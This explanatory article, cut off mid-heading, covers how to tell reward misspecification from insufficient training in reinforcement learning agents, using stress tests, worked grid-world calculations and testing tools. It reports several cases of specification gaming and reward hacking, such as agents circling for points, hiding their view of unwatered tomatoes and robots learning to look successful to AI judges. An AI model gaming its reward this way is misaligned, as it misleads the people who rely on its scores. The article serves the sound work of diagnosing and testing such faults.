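# Using stress-test scenarios to diagnose reward misspecification and insufficient training in reinforcement learning agents

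## Why a failing agent needs a diagnosis

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and feedback instead of giving it correct answers. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer network, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Game-playing programs made the method famous in the 2010s, and developers now also use it to train language models that solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools.

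Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop. At each time step the agent observes a state, meaning a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment answers with a reward and a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, usually a neural network. One run from a starting state to an end (a game won, a robot fallen over, a time limit reached) makes an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

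G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, even distant rewards count almost in full. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

The training budget is the amount of practice the agent gets, measured in steps of interaction or hours of computing. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so a single run is weak evidence.

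### Two ways to go wrong

The reward function an agent trains on (the written reward) seldom matches exactly what its designers want it to achieve (the intended objective). Reward misspecification is a fault in the written reward such that maximising it does not achieve the intended objective.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track racing well enough and trained the agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught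 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning had worked. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the target points as a shaping reward, a payment for intermediate steps that should make a task easier to learn, and point out that this one changed which policy was best. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that circling pays 1 point per step without end, while the finish line, three steps away, pays 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 circling is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and finishing is worth 8.1. A perfect learner will circle. (With γ = 0.8 the order flips, 5 against 6.4, so the discount factor is part of the specification too.)

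If the prize at the finish line is raised to 50, finishing is worth 40.5 and the written reward matches the intention. If the boat still circles, the reward no longer explains why. The boat may never have crossed the line during training, and so never collected the 50. That would be insufficient training, which means that too few steps, too little exploration (trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know) or too little variety in the training situations has left the agent far from the best policy for its written reward.

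### What an average score hides

Developers commonly judge an agent by its average return over test episodes drawn in the same way as the training episodes. An agent can have a good average even if its reward is misspecified or its training was insufficient.

Average reward cannot reveal that the reward is wrong, because it is calculated from that same reward. Bista gives a hypothetical but realistic example of a learned controller that routes traffic through a company's network. It earns a reward of 18.7, compared with 14.2 for the rule-based controller already in service. But the delay that only the slowest 5 percent of traffic exceeds rises from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds, which breaks the network's service guarantee. Bista concludes that longer training alone will not fix this, because the reward gives too little weight to those slow cases. To detect the problem, a tester needs a performance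 measure, a score of the intended objective that is not used in training.

Insufficient training is easy to miss for a different reason. Averaging obscures failures that occur in only a few situations. An agent that succeeds from 98 of 100 starting positions and crashes from the other two has a 98 percent success rate, but that figure doesn't show which positions cause the crashes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided a set of mathematics problems into five bands of difficulty, trained one specialist model on each band and tested every model on all five. The models had different strengths and weaknesses, yet their overall averages were nearly identical.

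An agent can also fail because it relies on something that never varies in training. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play very well by watching the paddle, and ordinary test games will never reveal this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 200 variations of Atari games built to catch such shortcuts. Most make the game easier, such as a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. On 15 variations also tested with people, the most robust type of standard deep-network agent lost more than half its performance on 10. People, who had practiced only the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, improved on 13. Added difficulty can hardly explain the agents' drop, so these tests give better evidence of shortcuts than the usual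 tests on harder levels.

To find these blind spots, a tester can run a stress test, which is a set of scenarios chosen because the agent is likely to fail in them or because its response reveals a particular fault. Each scenario is one test configuration, made up of a starting state, an environment layout and, where relevant, the behaviour of other agents. Simulators make stress testing practical. In *DreamTest* (2026), for instance, a configuration is a list of numbers from which the simulator builds an episode, and a search algorithm looks for lists that make a trained agent fail.

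Searching for failures is worthwhile because they tend to cluster. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) mapped the failures of agents trained with different algorithms in the same environment. It found solid blocks of failing scenarios in regions that knowledge of the task had already suggested, as well as unexpected isolated failures elsewhere. A modest random sample can miss a small block entirely, but a tester who has found one failure in it can usually find more nearby.

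A developer can start to diagnose a failing agent by comparing its perceived success, as measured by its reward, with its true success. In the robot experiments of *SOLE-R1* (2026), the only reward was an AI model's estimate of progress from video of the robot. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were the judges, failed runs mostly combined high perceived success with low true success, because the robots had learned to look successful. When the specialised SOLE-R1 model was the judge, both scores were more often low in failed runs, and the reward was sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. A developer who looked only at true success would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

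### Both faults in ordinary code

For *µPRL* (2024), Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues searched developers' posts and code for real faults in reinforcement learning programs. Building on an earlier catalogue, *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), they produced a taxonomy of 48 types of fault. They used it for mutation testing, the practice of planting known faults to see whether tests catch them.

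The entry "Suboptimal reward function" is the closest to reward misspecification. "Not enough episodes or iterations" is the plainest case of insufficient training, a run that stopped too early. A non-random starting state also belongs under insufficient training, because if every training episode starts from the same position, the agent may see only a small part of the environment however long it trains, and a scenario that starts anywhere else will be new to it.

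The fourth entry, sparse reward, is harder to classify. A reward given only on success may describe the intended objective perfectly but arrive so rarely that the agent never learns what earned it. By the definitions above, this is insufficient training, because the best policy for the written reward would be fine and the agent is far from it. Yet one natural fix is to add intermediate rewards, which can introduce misspecification, as they did in CoastRunners.

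The 2021 catalogue includes a typical case from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A developer had posted code for an agent that would not learn. According to the accepted answer, the cause was a lack of exploration, so rewriting the reward would have meant changing the wrong part of the program.

Collections like these show that both faults occur, but not how often, because people post about the problems they notice. A fault that keeps the average return high is easy to overlook, so misspecified rewards are probably more common than the posts suggest. Reading the code does not always reveal the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) planted a fault in a treasure-hunting game by cutting the value of a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which made it sensible for the agent to stay beside the small ones. That value is one constant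 among many in the program, and a reader would recognize it as a fault only by working out how an agent would behave under it.

### The price of a wrong guess

When an agent disappoints, the easiest thing to try is more training. If the reward is wrong, that can make matters worse.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run. The agent was a small language model learning to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts: one for a correct answer, one for an answer that matched the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The last four parts did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Around step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 percent of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000, its training score had climbed to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. At step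 1,302 the run collapsed, with outputs exceeding the length limit. Verma's team blamed the limit and doubled it, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416. The cause was the structure of the reward, which let the agent earn points for how it searched and used its sources even when its answers were wrong.

Accuracy can also start falling very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model training on legal questions and found that between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the written reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. Over the same steps, correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28, as the model learned to avoid committing to an answer.

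Whether more training on a flawed reward lowers real quality depends on whether the reward's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation is pushing towards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a written reward that equals the true one plus a constant. Its value is wrong everywhere, but it still ranks every output correctly, so selecting harder for it does no systematic harm. Other imperfect rewards can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it states that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower real quality.

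The two faults can also mask each other. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a poorer one may miss it and end up closer to the intended behaviour. An agent can therefore look sound because it hasn't been trained well enough to find the loophole. A developer who then trains it properly will see it get worse and may well blame the new training.

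The opposite mistake is to rewrite a sound reward when the agent is under-trained. This requires a new training run, makes old and new returns impossible to compare, and may introduce a loophole, without fixing the shortfall in training. The mistake is easy to make. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, reports an under-trained agent that was at first mistaken for a case of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns high written reward while failing the intended objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested simple automatic rules for spotting reward hacking and got false alarms in some environments.

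### The order of work

Bista advises developers to test the environment before tuning the training settings, and to check the reward and the action logs before changing the algorithm. Stress testing requires similar discipline, which the boat example can illustrate.

The tester should first define failure, for instance as not crossing the finish line within three minutes on a course that some other policy could complete in that time. The scenarios should then include starts at different points along the course, some beside the lagoon and some far from it, and a few courses with the lagoon's targets removed. The tester should also check the scenarios by running boats with known faults through them, because if a faulty boat can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that a boat works.

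The cause of the boat's failure is worth investigating only after that. The first question is whether circling earns more than finishing under the written reward. If it does not, the next is whether more practice, or more varied practice, would bring the boat to the finish line. The cause may be neither the reward nor insufficient training. A sensor may be giving wrong readings, or the agent may show goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations after training on a correct reward. Developers then repair the faulty part and retest the boat on both old and new scenarios, because it may have learned to pass only the old ones.

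## How the same behaviour can have opposite causes

An agent that steers a boat in endless circles may do so because its reward is misspecified or because it has had too little training, and a video of the boat would look the same either way. We can calculate which cause is responsible only when the task is very small. *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool whose author at first mistook an under-trained agent for a reward hacker, contains such a task.

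The task takes place on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time. Two cells are walls, and two are pits that end the episode. The agent receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.95.

Students can edit these numbers. When they change the pit reward from −10 to +5, the trained agent ends in a pit in all 10 runs, each with a different seed. The same happens in all 10 runs at +20. The intended objective is still to reach the goal and stay out of the pits, so the agent fails every time, but the failures at +5 and +20 have opposite causes.

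### What each path is worth

The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps. The agent pays 0.1 on each of the first seven and collects 10 on the eighth, so the route is worth

0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.983 − 0.603 = 6.380

The nearest pit is four steps away. With a pit reward of R, walking into it is worth

0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

The route into a pit is worth 0.857R − 0.285, which is 4.00 when R is 5 and 16.86 when R is 20. The route to the goal is worth 6.380, so the two are equal when R is 7.774. Under the written reward, the best policy is to walk to the goal when R is below this threshold and into a pit when R is above it. *Q-Learning Lab* confirms these figures with value iteration, which computes the best achievable return from every cell by repeatedly updating all the values until they stop changing.

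So at +5 the agent settles for 4.00 when 6.38 is available under the very reward it trained on. To see how that happens, it helps to look at the learning rule. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each cell s, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new cell, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The learning rate α, 0.3 by default, sets how far the entry moves. All entries start at zero. The first fall into a pit raises the value of that last step to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, later falls push it towards 5, and the steps leading up to it gain value in turn. The agent picks a random action 30 percent of the time and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. Actions that have not led to a pit or the goal have small negative values, so the route to the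 pit soon looks best. The goal is twice as far away, and each fall ends the episode before the agent can get there. In the +5 runs, 100 percent of the training episodes ended in a pit, so the agent had almost no experience of the goal.

At +20 the agent also goes to the pit, but this time the pit is the best destination under the written reward, so the agent has successfully optimised the wrong reward. This doesn't show that it explored any better than at +5, because running to the nearest payoff happens to be optimal at +20, though not at +5.

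### Splitting the shortfall

The comparison can be put into one line of arithmetic. Write J for the return of a policy when the pits count −10, as the designers intended. Walking to the goal then has J = 6.38, and walking into the nearest pit has J = −8.86. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best policy for the intended objective and the policy it actually learned, and it splits like this:

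J(best for intended) − J(trained) = [J(best for intended) − J(best for written)] + [J(best for written) − J(trained)]

The first bracket is the reward term, the loss that even a perfect learner would have because of the written reward. The second is the training term, the difference between a perfect learner and the actual agent. The equation holds for any numbers because its right-hand side subtracts one quantity and adds it back.

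The total is 6.38 − (−8.86) = 15.24 in both cases. At +5, the best policy for the written reward still walks to the goal, so the reward term is 0 and the training term is 15.24. At +20, the best policy for the written reward walks into the pit, as the agent does, so the reward term is 15.24 and the training term is 0.

It matters that J scores all three policies on the same scale. A large gap between the agent's written return and its intended return is not enough to blame the reward, because it doesn't show whether the agent could have done better under the reward it had. The gap is large at both +5, where it is 4.00 − (−8.86) = 12.86, and +20, where it is 25.72. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that this gap changes with the units and the zero point of the written reward, and recommends reporting the two scores separately.

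*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines the same quantity as the reward term, for agents that act on a reconstructed reward, and notes that it is zero if the wrong reward still leads to the right behaviour. In the grid, a perfect learner loses nothing when the pit reward is 15 points too high, but loses the full 15.24 when it is 30 points too high. Between a pit reward of 7.7 and one of 7.8, the whole 15.24 moves from the training term to the reward term, even if the agent behaves identically. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general bound on this kind of loss and points out that one large overestimate can be enough to cause it.

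Some researchers would call the +5 reward misspecified too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* applies the word to any written reward that fails to preserve the true order of preference. The +5 reward fails to do so because it scores falling into a pit above wandering without ever finishing, which reverses the intended order. By the definition used here, the +5 reward is not misspecified, because maximising it still brings the agent to the goal. The stricter definition is a useful warning, however, because a wrongly ordered reward can do harm without changing which policy is best.

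The +5 agent is an example of that harm. The positive reward in the pit kept it from finding the goal. With the original pit reward of −10, the same learning rule reached the best possible return within 600 episodes at every exploration rate tested. Restoring that reward should therefore fix the failure even though its reward term is zero, because the split measures where the loss arises, which is not always where it is easiest to fix.

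*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows a similar effect in language models that learn from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. It proves that even if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, training can be arbitrarily slow when the answers the language model is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. A far less accurate reward model with more spread between its scores can improve the true quality of the answers sooner. With the accurate reward model, the reward term is zero, but the training term stays large for any realistic amount of training.

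### Where the split becomes less tidy

The training term can be negative, but the reward term cannot, because no policy does better on the intended objective than the best one. Suppose the pits give a reward of 20 and an agent still walks to the goal, by luck or because training stopped early. Its reward term is 15.24 and its training term is −15.24, so its total shortfall is 0 and the weak training completely hides the bad reward.

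Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded something close to this in language models. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a cheap AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training marked answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. If we treat the step-600 model as the best policy under the training reward, the step-200 model has a training term of about −21.5 points. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and could not cause them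 to rise and then fall.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards and computed how policies change as the proxy is optimised more strongly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Performance that declines as an agent becomes more capable is therefore a useful clue to a faulty reward, but many faulty rewards will not cause this decline.

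Both faults can be present at once. Suppose the pits stay at −10 but the step cost of 0.1 becomes a bonus of 0.6. If episodes have no time limit, wandering forever is now worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.95) = 12, while walking straight to the goal is worth about 10.6, so a perfect learner would wander forever. Under the intended reward, endless wandering has J = −0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = −2. If an agent with very little training walks into the nearest pit, the behaviour and the total of 15.24 are the same as before, but the reward term is now 8.38 and the training term is 6.86. More training alone would make the agent wander instead of fall, and repairing the reward but training just as briefly might well produce another agent that falls.

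Ties between policies cause a different difficulty. Most are harmless. The grid has eight shortest routes to the goal, for example, all equally good under both rewards, and *Q-Learning Lab* allows for such ties by counting any of the best moves from a cell as correct. But if the pit reward is exactly at the threshold, going to the goal and going to the pit are equally good under the written reward and differ by 15.24 under the intended one. The tester can then use either as "the best policy for the written reward" in the formula. If an agent falls into the pit, the whole loss is attributed to training if the tester uses the goal policy, and to the reward if the tester uses the pit policy. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) deals with a similar ambiguity by assuming the worst of the tied solutions, which here would attribute the loss to the reward. That convention is reasonable, since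 a reward that makes the goal and a pit equally good is a poor reward. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal.

The split also applies to only one scenario at a time. With a pit reward of 9, a perfect learner that starts in the top-left corner walks into a pit, because the pit is worth 7.43 from there and the goal is worth 6.38. If it starts in a cell beside the goal, it goes to the goal, which gives 10 immediately, because the nearest pit is worth 7.93. The reward term is 15.24 for the corner start and 0 for the start beside the goal. A tester who tried only starts near the goal would miss the fault in the reward.

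The definition of the best policy is also partly a choice. A small neural network may be unable to represent the best policy, however long it trains. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this limit from the optimiser's failure to find the best policy that the network can represent. It calls the limit a "misspecification gap", though the limit comes from the network and not from the reward. The split above counts both problems in the training term, so a large training term does not show that more training would help.

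### Without the exact optimum

This arithmetic depends on knowing the best policy for the written reward, which nobody knows for most tasks. Finding it takes a lot of work even for standard test problems. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact optima for 155 tasks from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles. To do so, they used only tasks without randomness, limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and listed every reachable state, which meant over 100 million states in some tasks. Nobody can make such a list for a robot in the real world or a language model writing free text.

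Their results also indicate how common the training term is. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 tasks. In the other 60, it fell short under the task's own reward, though the count does not show by how much. Completing a training run therefore does not guarantee that an agent has optimised its reward.

In larger tasks the tester has to fall back on the best return known from any source, which may be too low. A later section covers these substitutes. In the grid at +5, for example, all ten runs ended in a pit. Someone who had only those runs would take 4.00 as the best known return, see that the agent had reached it, and wrongly conclude that the reward was misspecified. One successful walk to the goal, found by any means, would correct the mistake by showing that a higher return was possible.

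With that caution, the tester can compare the agent's return under the written reward with the best known return, and look at its performance measure alongside. Failures with a low return and failures with a high return are both fairly common in practice. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, had written for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. With 21.2 percent of Eureka's rewards and 12.6 percent of URDP's, both the reward collected and the success rate stayed near zero. With 10.4 and 4.7 percent, respectively, the agent earned a high reward but failed the task. In one of these cases, the agent was supposed to open a pair of scissors but collected reward by holding them slightly open.

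Runs with low reward and low success can have a faulty reward function even when they look undertrained. In a task where two hands had to lift a pot, the generated reward included the pot's momentary speed, which seems relevant but fluctuated so much that the agent could not learn from it. More training would probably not have helped.

Any cut-off between "near" and "far" is a judgement. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, for instance, flags possible reward hacking when the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 percent, but calls this rule a heuristic, not proof. The four combinations in the table are likewise best used as a guide to what to test next.

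| | Performance measure good | Performance measure bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Written return near the best known** | Suggests that reward and training are both adequate for these scenarios. Cannot prove that they hold in other scenarios, or that a stronger learner would not find a loophole. | Suggests a misspecified reward, as with the pit at +20. Cannot prove it, because the best known return may itself be poor, as when every run at +5 ends in a pit. |
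| **Written return far from the best known** | Suggests that the reward favours something other than the intended objective and that weak training is hiding this, as when an agent walks to the goal although the pits pay 20. Cannot prove that more training would do harm, because the missing return may come from something harmless. | Suggests insufficient training, as with the pit at +5 once someone has found the route to the goal. Cannot prove that the reward is sound, or that more practice would help: the reward may be too hard to learn from, or the network too small. |

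## Deciding what counts as an avoidable failure

Comparing an agent's written return with its performance measure is useful only if the tester knows that the agent failed and could have done better. Both are obvious on the 5-by-5 grid, where falling into a pit is a failure and an eight-step route to the goal exists. Neither may be obvious in a flight simulator or an online shop. A tester who counts unavoidable failures will send developers looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

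In software testing, an oracle is the procedure that decides whether a result counts as a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review, gives the easy example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The right answers are known, so the function is simple to check. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. It is harder for trained agents, because an episode can contain hundreds of decisions, many with no single right answer.

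### Judging failure without the reward

One solution is to judge the agent by a hidden performance measure. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built one into each of the small environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. They call this measure R* and the written reward R. An environment poses a "specification problem" if R and R* differ, and a "robustness problem" if they are identical. An agent that fails a robustness problem can't have been misled by its reward, because the reward is the intended objective.

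The boat race is a grid version of CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R* measures its net clockwise progress around the track in 100 steps. Stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing around the track but makes no progress. In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes. R counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while R* counts those that are actually watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. In a third environment, a box blocks the agent's path. R rewards only reaching the goal, while R* also subtracts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because the agent cannot put it back from there.

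Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In all three of these environments, both algorithms earned high reward but scored poorly on R*. Weak training probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had tuned the algorithms until they maximised the visible reward well, and had dropped the worst quarter of the 20 runs.

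The result in the lava world, a robustness problem, has a different cause. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test moves the bridge by one cell. A quick crossing scores above zero, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Both algorithms had practised on a single layout, so by the definitions used here this is insufficient training, through too little variety. (Researchers have since put language models through similar grids, which a later section covers.)

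A performance measure can be wrong too. One of the environments tests whether an agent will press a button that stops people from interrupting it. Its R* equals the reward on episodes without an interruption, and Leike and colleagues admit that this only approximates what they mean by safe behaviour. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. They also point out that doing nothing is safe in all these environments, yet an agent that does nothing may score lower on R* than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A tester therefore has to look at the episode to interpret a low score. Each measure was also written for one environment, so a tester with a new task has to write a new one.

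#### Rules for an agent's predictions

A tester who cannot write a complete score may still be able to write rules that a competent agent should never break. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts this idea from CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops to attack the opponent's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later under many combinations of moves, and it searches two moves ahead. The rules apply to these predictions, not to the agent's moves. For instance, a base can never regain health, troops cannot appear without a building that produces them, and swapping the map's top and bottom lanes should swap the prediction in the same way.

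This agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against a range of other trained agents. In one game that it lost, the developers found that about a quarter of its predicted transitions (26,540 of 103,520) had the enemy's top base regaining more than 5 points of health. They also found 663 predicted states that contained Immortals, a type of troop, but no building to produce them. The same mistake occurred twice with Banelings, a cheaper type. The agent rarely buys Immortals, and the developers suspected that it had too little experience with them.

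That is a plausible sign of insufficient training, but nobody retrained the agent to check. The developers also didn't examine games that the agent won, so the false predictions may have had little to do with the defeat. A broken rule of this kind is a reason to investigate, but the tester still needs a separate standard for deciding whether the agent failed the task.

The rules can also be mistaken. Lam and colleagues asked seven graduate students who were new to the game to write rules after a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game's rules and 12 described what is usually true. The other 16 rested on a wrong assumption about the game, so about one rule in eight would have marked an agent wrong when it was right. The method also requires an agent whose predictions people can read, but many agents map observations directly to actions.

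#### Comparing a hard scenario with an easier one

Metamorphic testing gets around the oracle problem by comparing two runs instead of checking one run against a known answer. Nobody can fully define what a cat looks like, to take an example from *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), but a rotated picture of a cat should still show a cat. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give the general form of such a metamorphic relation:

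for all x and y: r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y))

If two inputs x and y to a program P stand in the relation r_in, their outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in the relation r_out. To test a policy, we choose y to be an easier version of scenario x. If the policy solves x, it should also solve y.

Gimitest is an open-source tool for tests of this and other kinds. Gross and colleagues demonstrated it on Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They took starting states that a trained policy could handle and made them easier by tilting the pole closer to upright. The policy failed the easier version in over 100 cases, typically ones with larger or negative starting angles and positions. They do not report how many starting states they tested this way, so the result does not show how common these failures are.

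Unlike a hidden score, this kind of test also gives evidence that the failure was avoidable. The policy has just solved something harder, so some policy should be able to solve the easier scenario. The same reasoning applies to the simplified Atari games described earlier.

This reasoning depends on the tester correctly judging which scenario is easier, though. Suppose a pole leans to the right and is already swinging back towards upright. Starting it closer to upright at the same speed may carry it past the top and over the other side, which makes the scenario harder. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) therefore treats a broken relation as a sign that a fault is very likely, but not certain. A relation can also miss faults. A policy that drops the pole every time never breaks this one, because it never solves the harder scenario.

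### Showing that success was possible

Gross and colleagues also tested a policy that lands a spacecraft in the simulator Lunar Lander. They varied the push that the craft receives at the start and counted a crash or a disappearance from view as a failure. The policy was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. But perhaps no policy could have landed the craft safely from some of those starts, and the test doesn't check whether a failure was avoidable.

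*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for deciding whether an agent's failure was avoidable. Differential testing runs the same input through two systems and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. AIProbe compares the agent with a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task safely. The tool needs a simulator, but no access to the agent's policy or training.

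First, AIProbe samples configurations. It divides each setting's range into equal intervals and draws values from every interval, so the sample covers the whole range. In Lava, where an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, the settings are the grid's size (3 to 50 cells a side) and the number of lava tiles. For each grid, AIProbe then draws positions for the lava tiles, the start and the goal.

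AIProbe's planner then tries to solve each task. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's reward or model of the world. It estimates how many actions separate the start from the goal, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever each one ends. For a goal 19 columns and 21 rows away on a 32-by-32 grid, the estimate is 124 actions, because the planner measures distance in hundredths of the grid's width. When a sequence leads into an unsafe state, the planner backs up and tries another. If this finds no solution, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which explores every state reachable in one action, then in two, and so on.

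The agent then attempts the tasks that the planner has solved. If it fails one, AIProbe records an agent error, which counts as an avoidable failure in this report. If the planner found no solution, AIProbe records an environment error instead.

#### What the counts can and cannot identify

Mehta and colleagues used five domains: Lava; ACAS Xu, in which an aircraft avoids an intruder; Cooperative Navigation, in which three agents each occupy a landmark without colliding; the game Flappy Bird; and Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground. In each domain they tested an unaltered agent and three damaged ones. One lacked important information about its surroundings, one had a faulty reward, and one had both defects. In Cooperative Navigation, for example, the missing information was the positions of the other agents, and the faulty reward left out the penalty for collisions. The table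 gives the average results from 10,000 tasks for each of 10 seeds. It omits Bipedal Walker because the planner could not work with that domain's physics engine, which is not fully deterministic.

| Domain | Tasks the planner solved | Tasks judged impossible | Errors: unaltered agent | Errors: missing information | Errors: faulty reward | Errors: both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
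| Cooperative Navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

The Lava row shows why avoidability needs to be checked. The unaltered agent completed only 32 percent of its tasks but made no avoidable mistakes. The other 68 percent were impossible, usually because the sampling had put too much lava in the way. A developer who saw only the success rate might have spent weeks retraining the agent unnecessarily.

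In the same row, the three damaged agents have identical error counts, although one has a sound reward but too little information and another has enough information but a faulty reward. This is probably because the Lava agent plans its route from a model of the grid instead of learning by trial. If the model contains no lava, or contains lava that carries no penalty, the best plan is the same short route straight through the lava. The two faults then lead to the same steps, so counting failures cannot distinguish them.

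In ACAS Xu, the unaltered agent makes about twice as many errors as any of the damaged ones, so a tester who ranked the agents by their failures would rank the sound one worst. According to Mehta and colleagues, the damaged agents avoided collisions because they flew faster and covered more distance. That explanation is incomplete, because the agent's five commands are four turns and an all-clear, and none of them sets the speed. Mehta and colleagues also describe the planted reward fault as giving too much weight to the distance between the aircraft, but the altered formula divides that distance by 1,000,000 instead of 60,261, which makes the term about 17 times smaller.

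That ranking is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives conflicting failure counts for the unaltered ACAS Xu agent. The table above implies 288 failures, 263 avoidable and 25 not. The total is 54 in a comparison with two other search methods. It is 483 in a comparison with scenarios written by the language model GPT-4o, while the damaged agents have between 116 and 140. If 54 is correct, the unaltered agent is the best of the four after all.

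Flappy Bird has a similar gap, with 7,992 failures in one place and 1,201 in another. The larger figure probably includes tasks on which the planner ran out of time. Time limits cannot explain the gap in ACAS Xu, because the planner reached a verdict on practically every task there. For Lava, the unaltered agent's totals match, but the comparison with GPT-4o gives each damaged agent 6,815 failures, while the table implies 8,953.

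The ACAS Xu result is therefore weak evidence. The lesson from Lava is more reliable because it depends on how a planning agent works rather than on the exact number of failures. Mehta and colleagues say that AIProbe does not identify which modelling or training step caused an error. It only narrows the list of failures to those worth diagnosing.

### When the planner finds no solution

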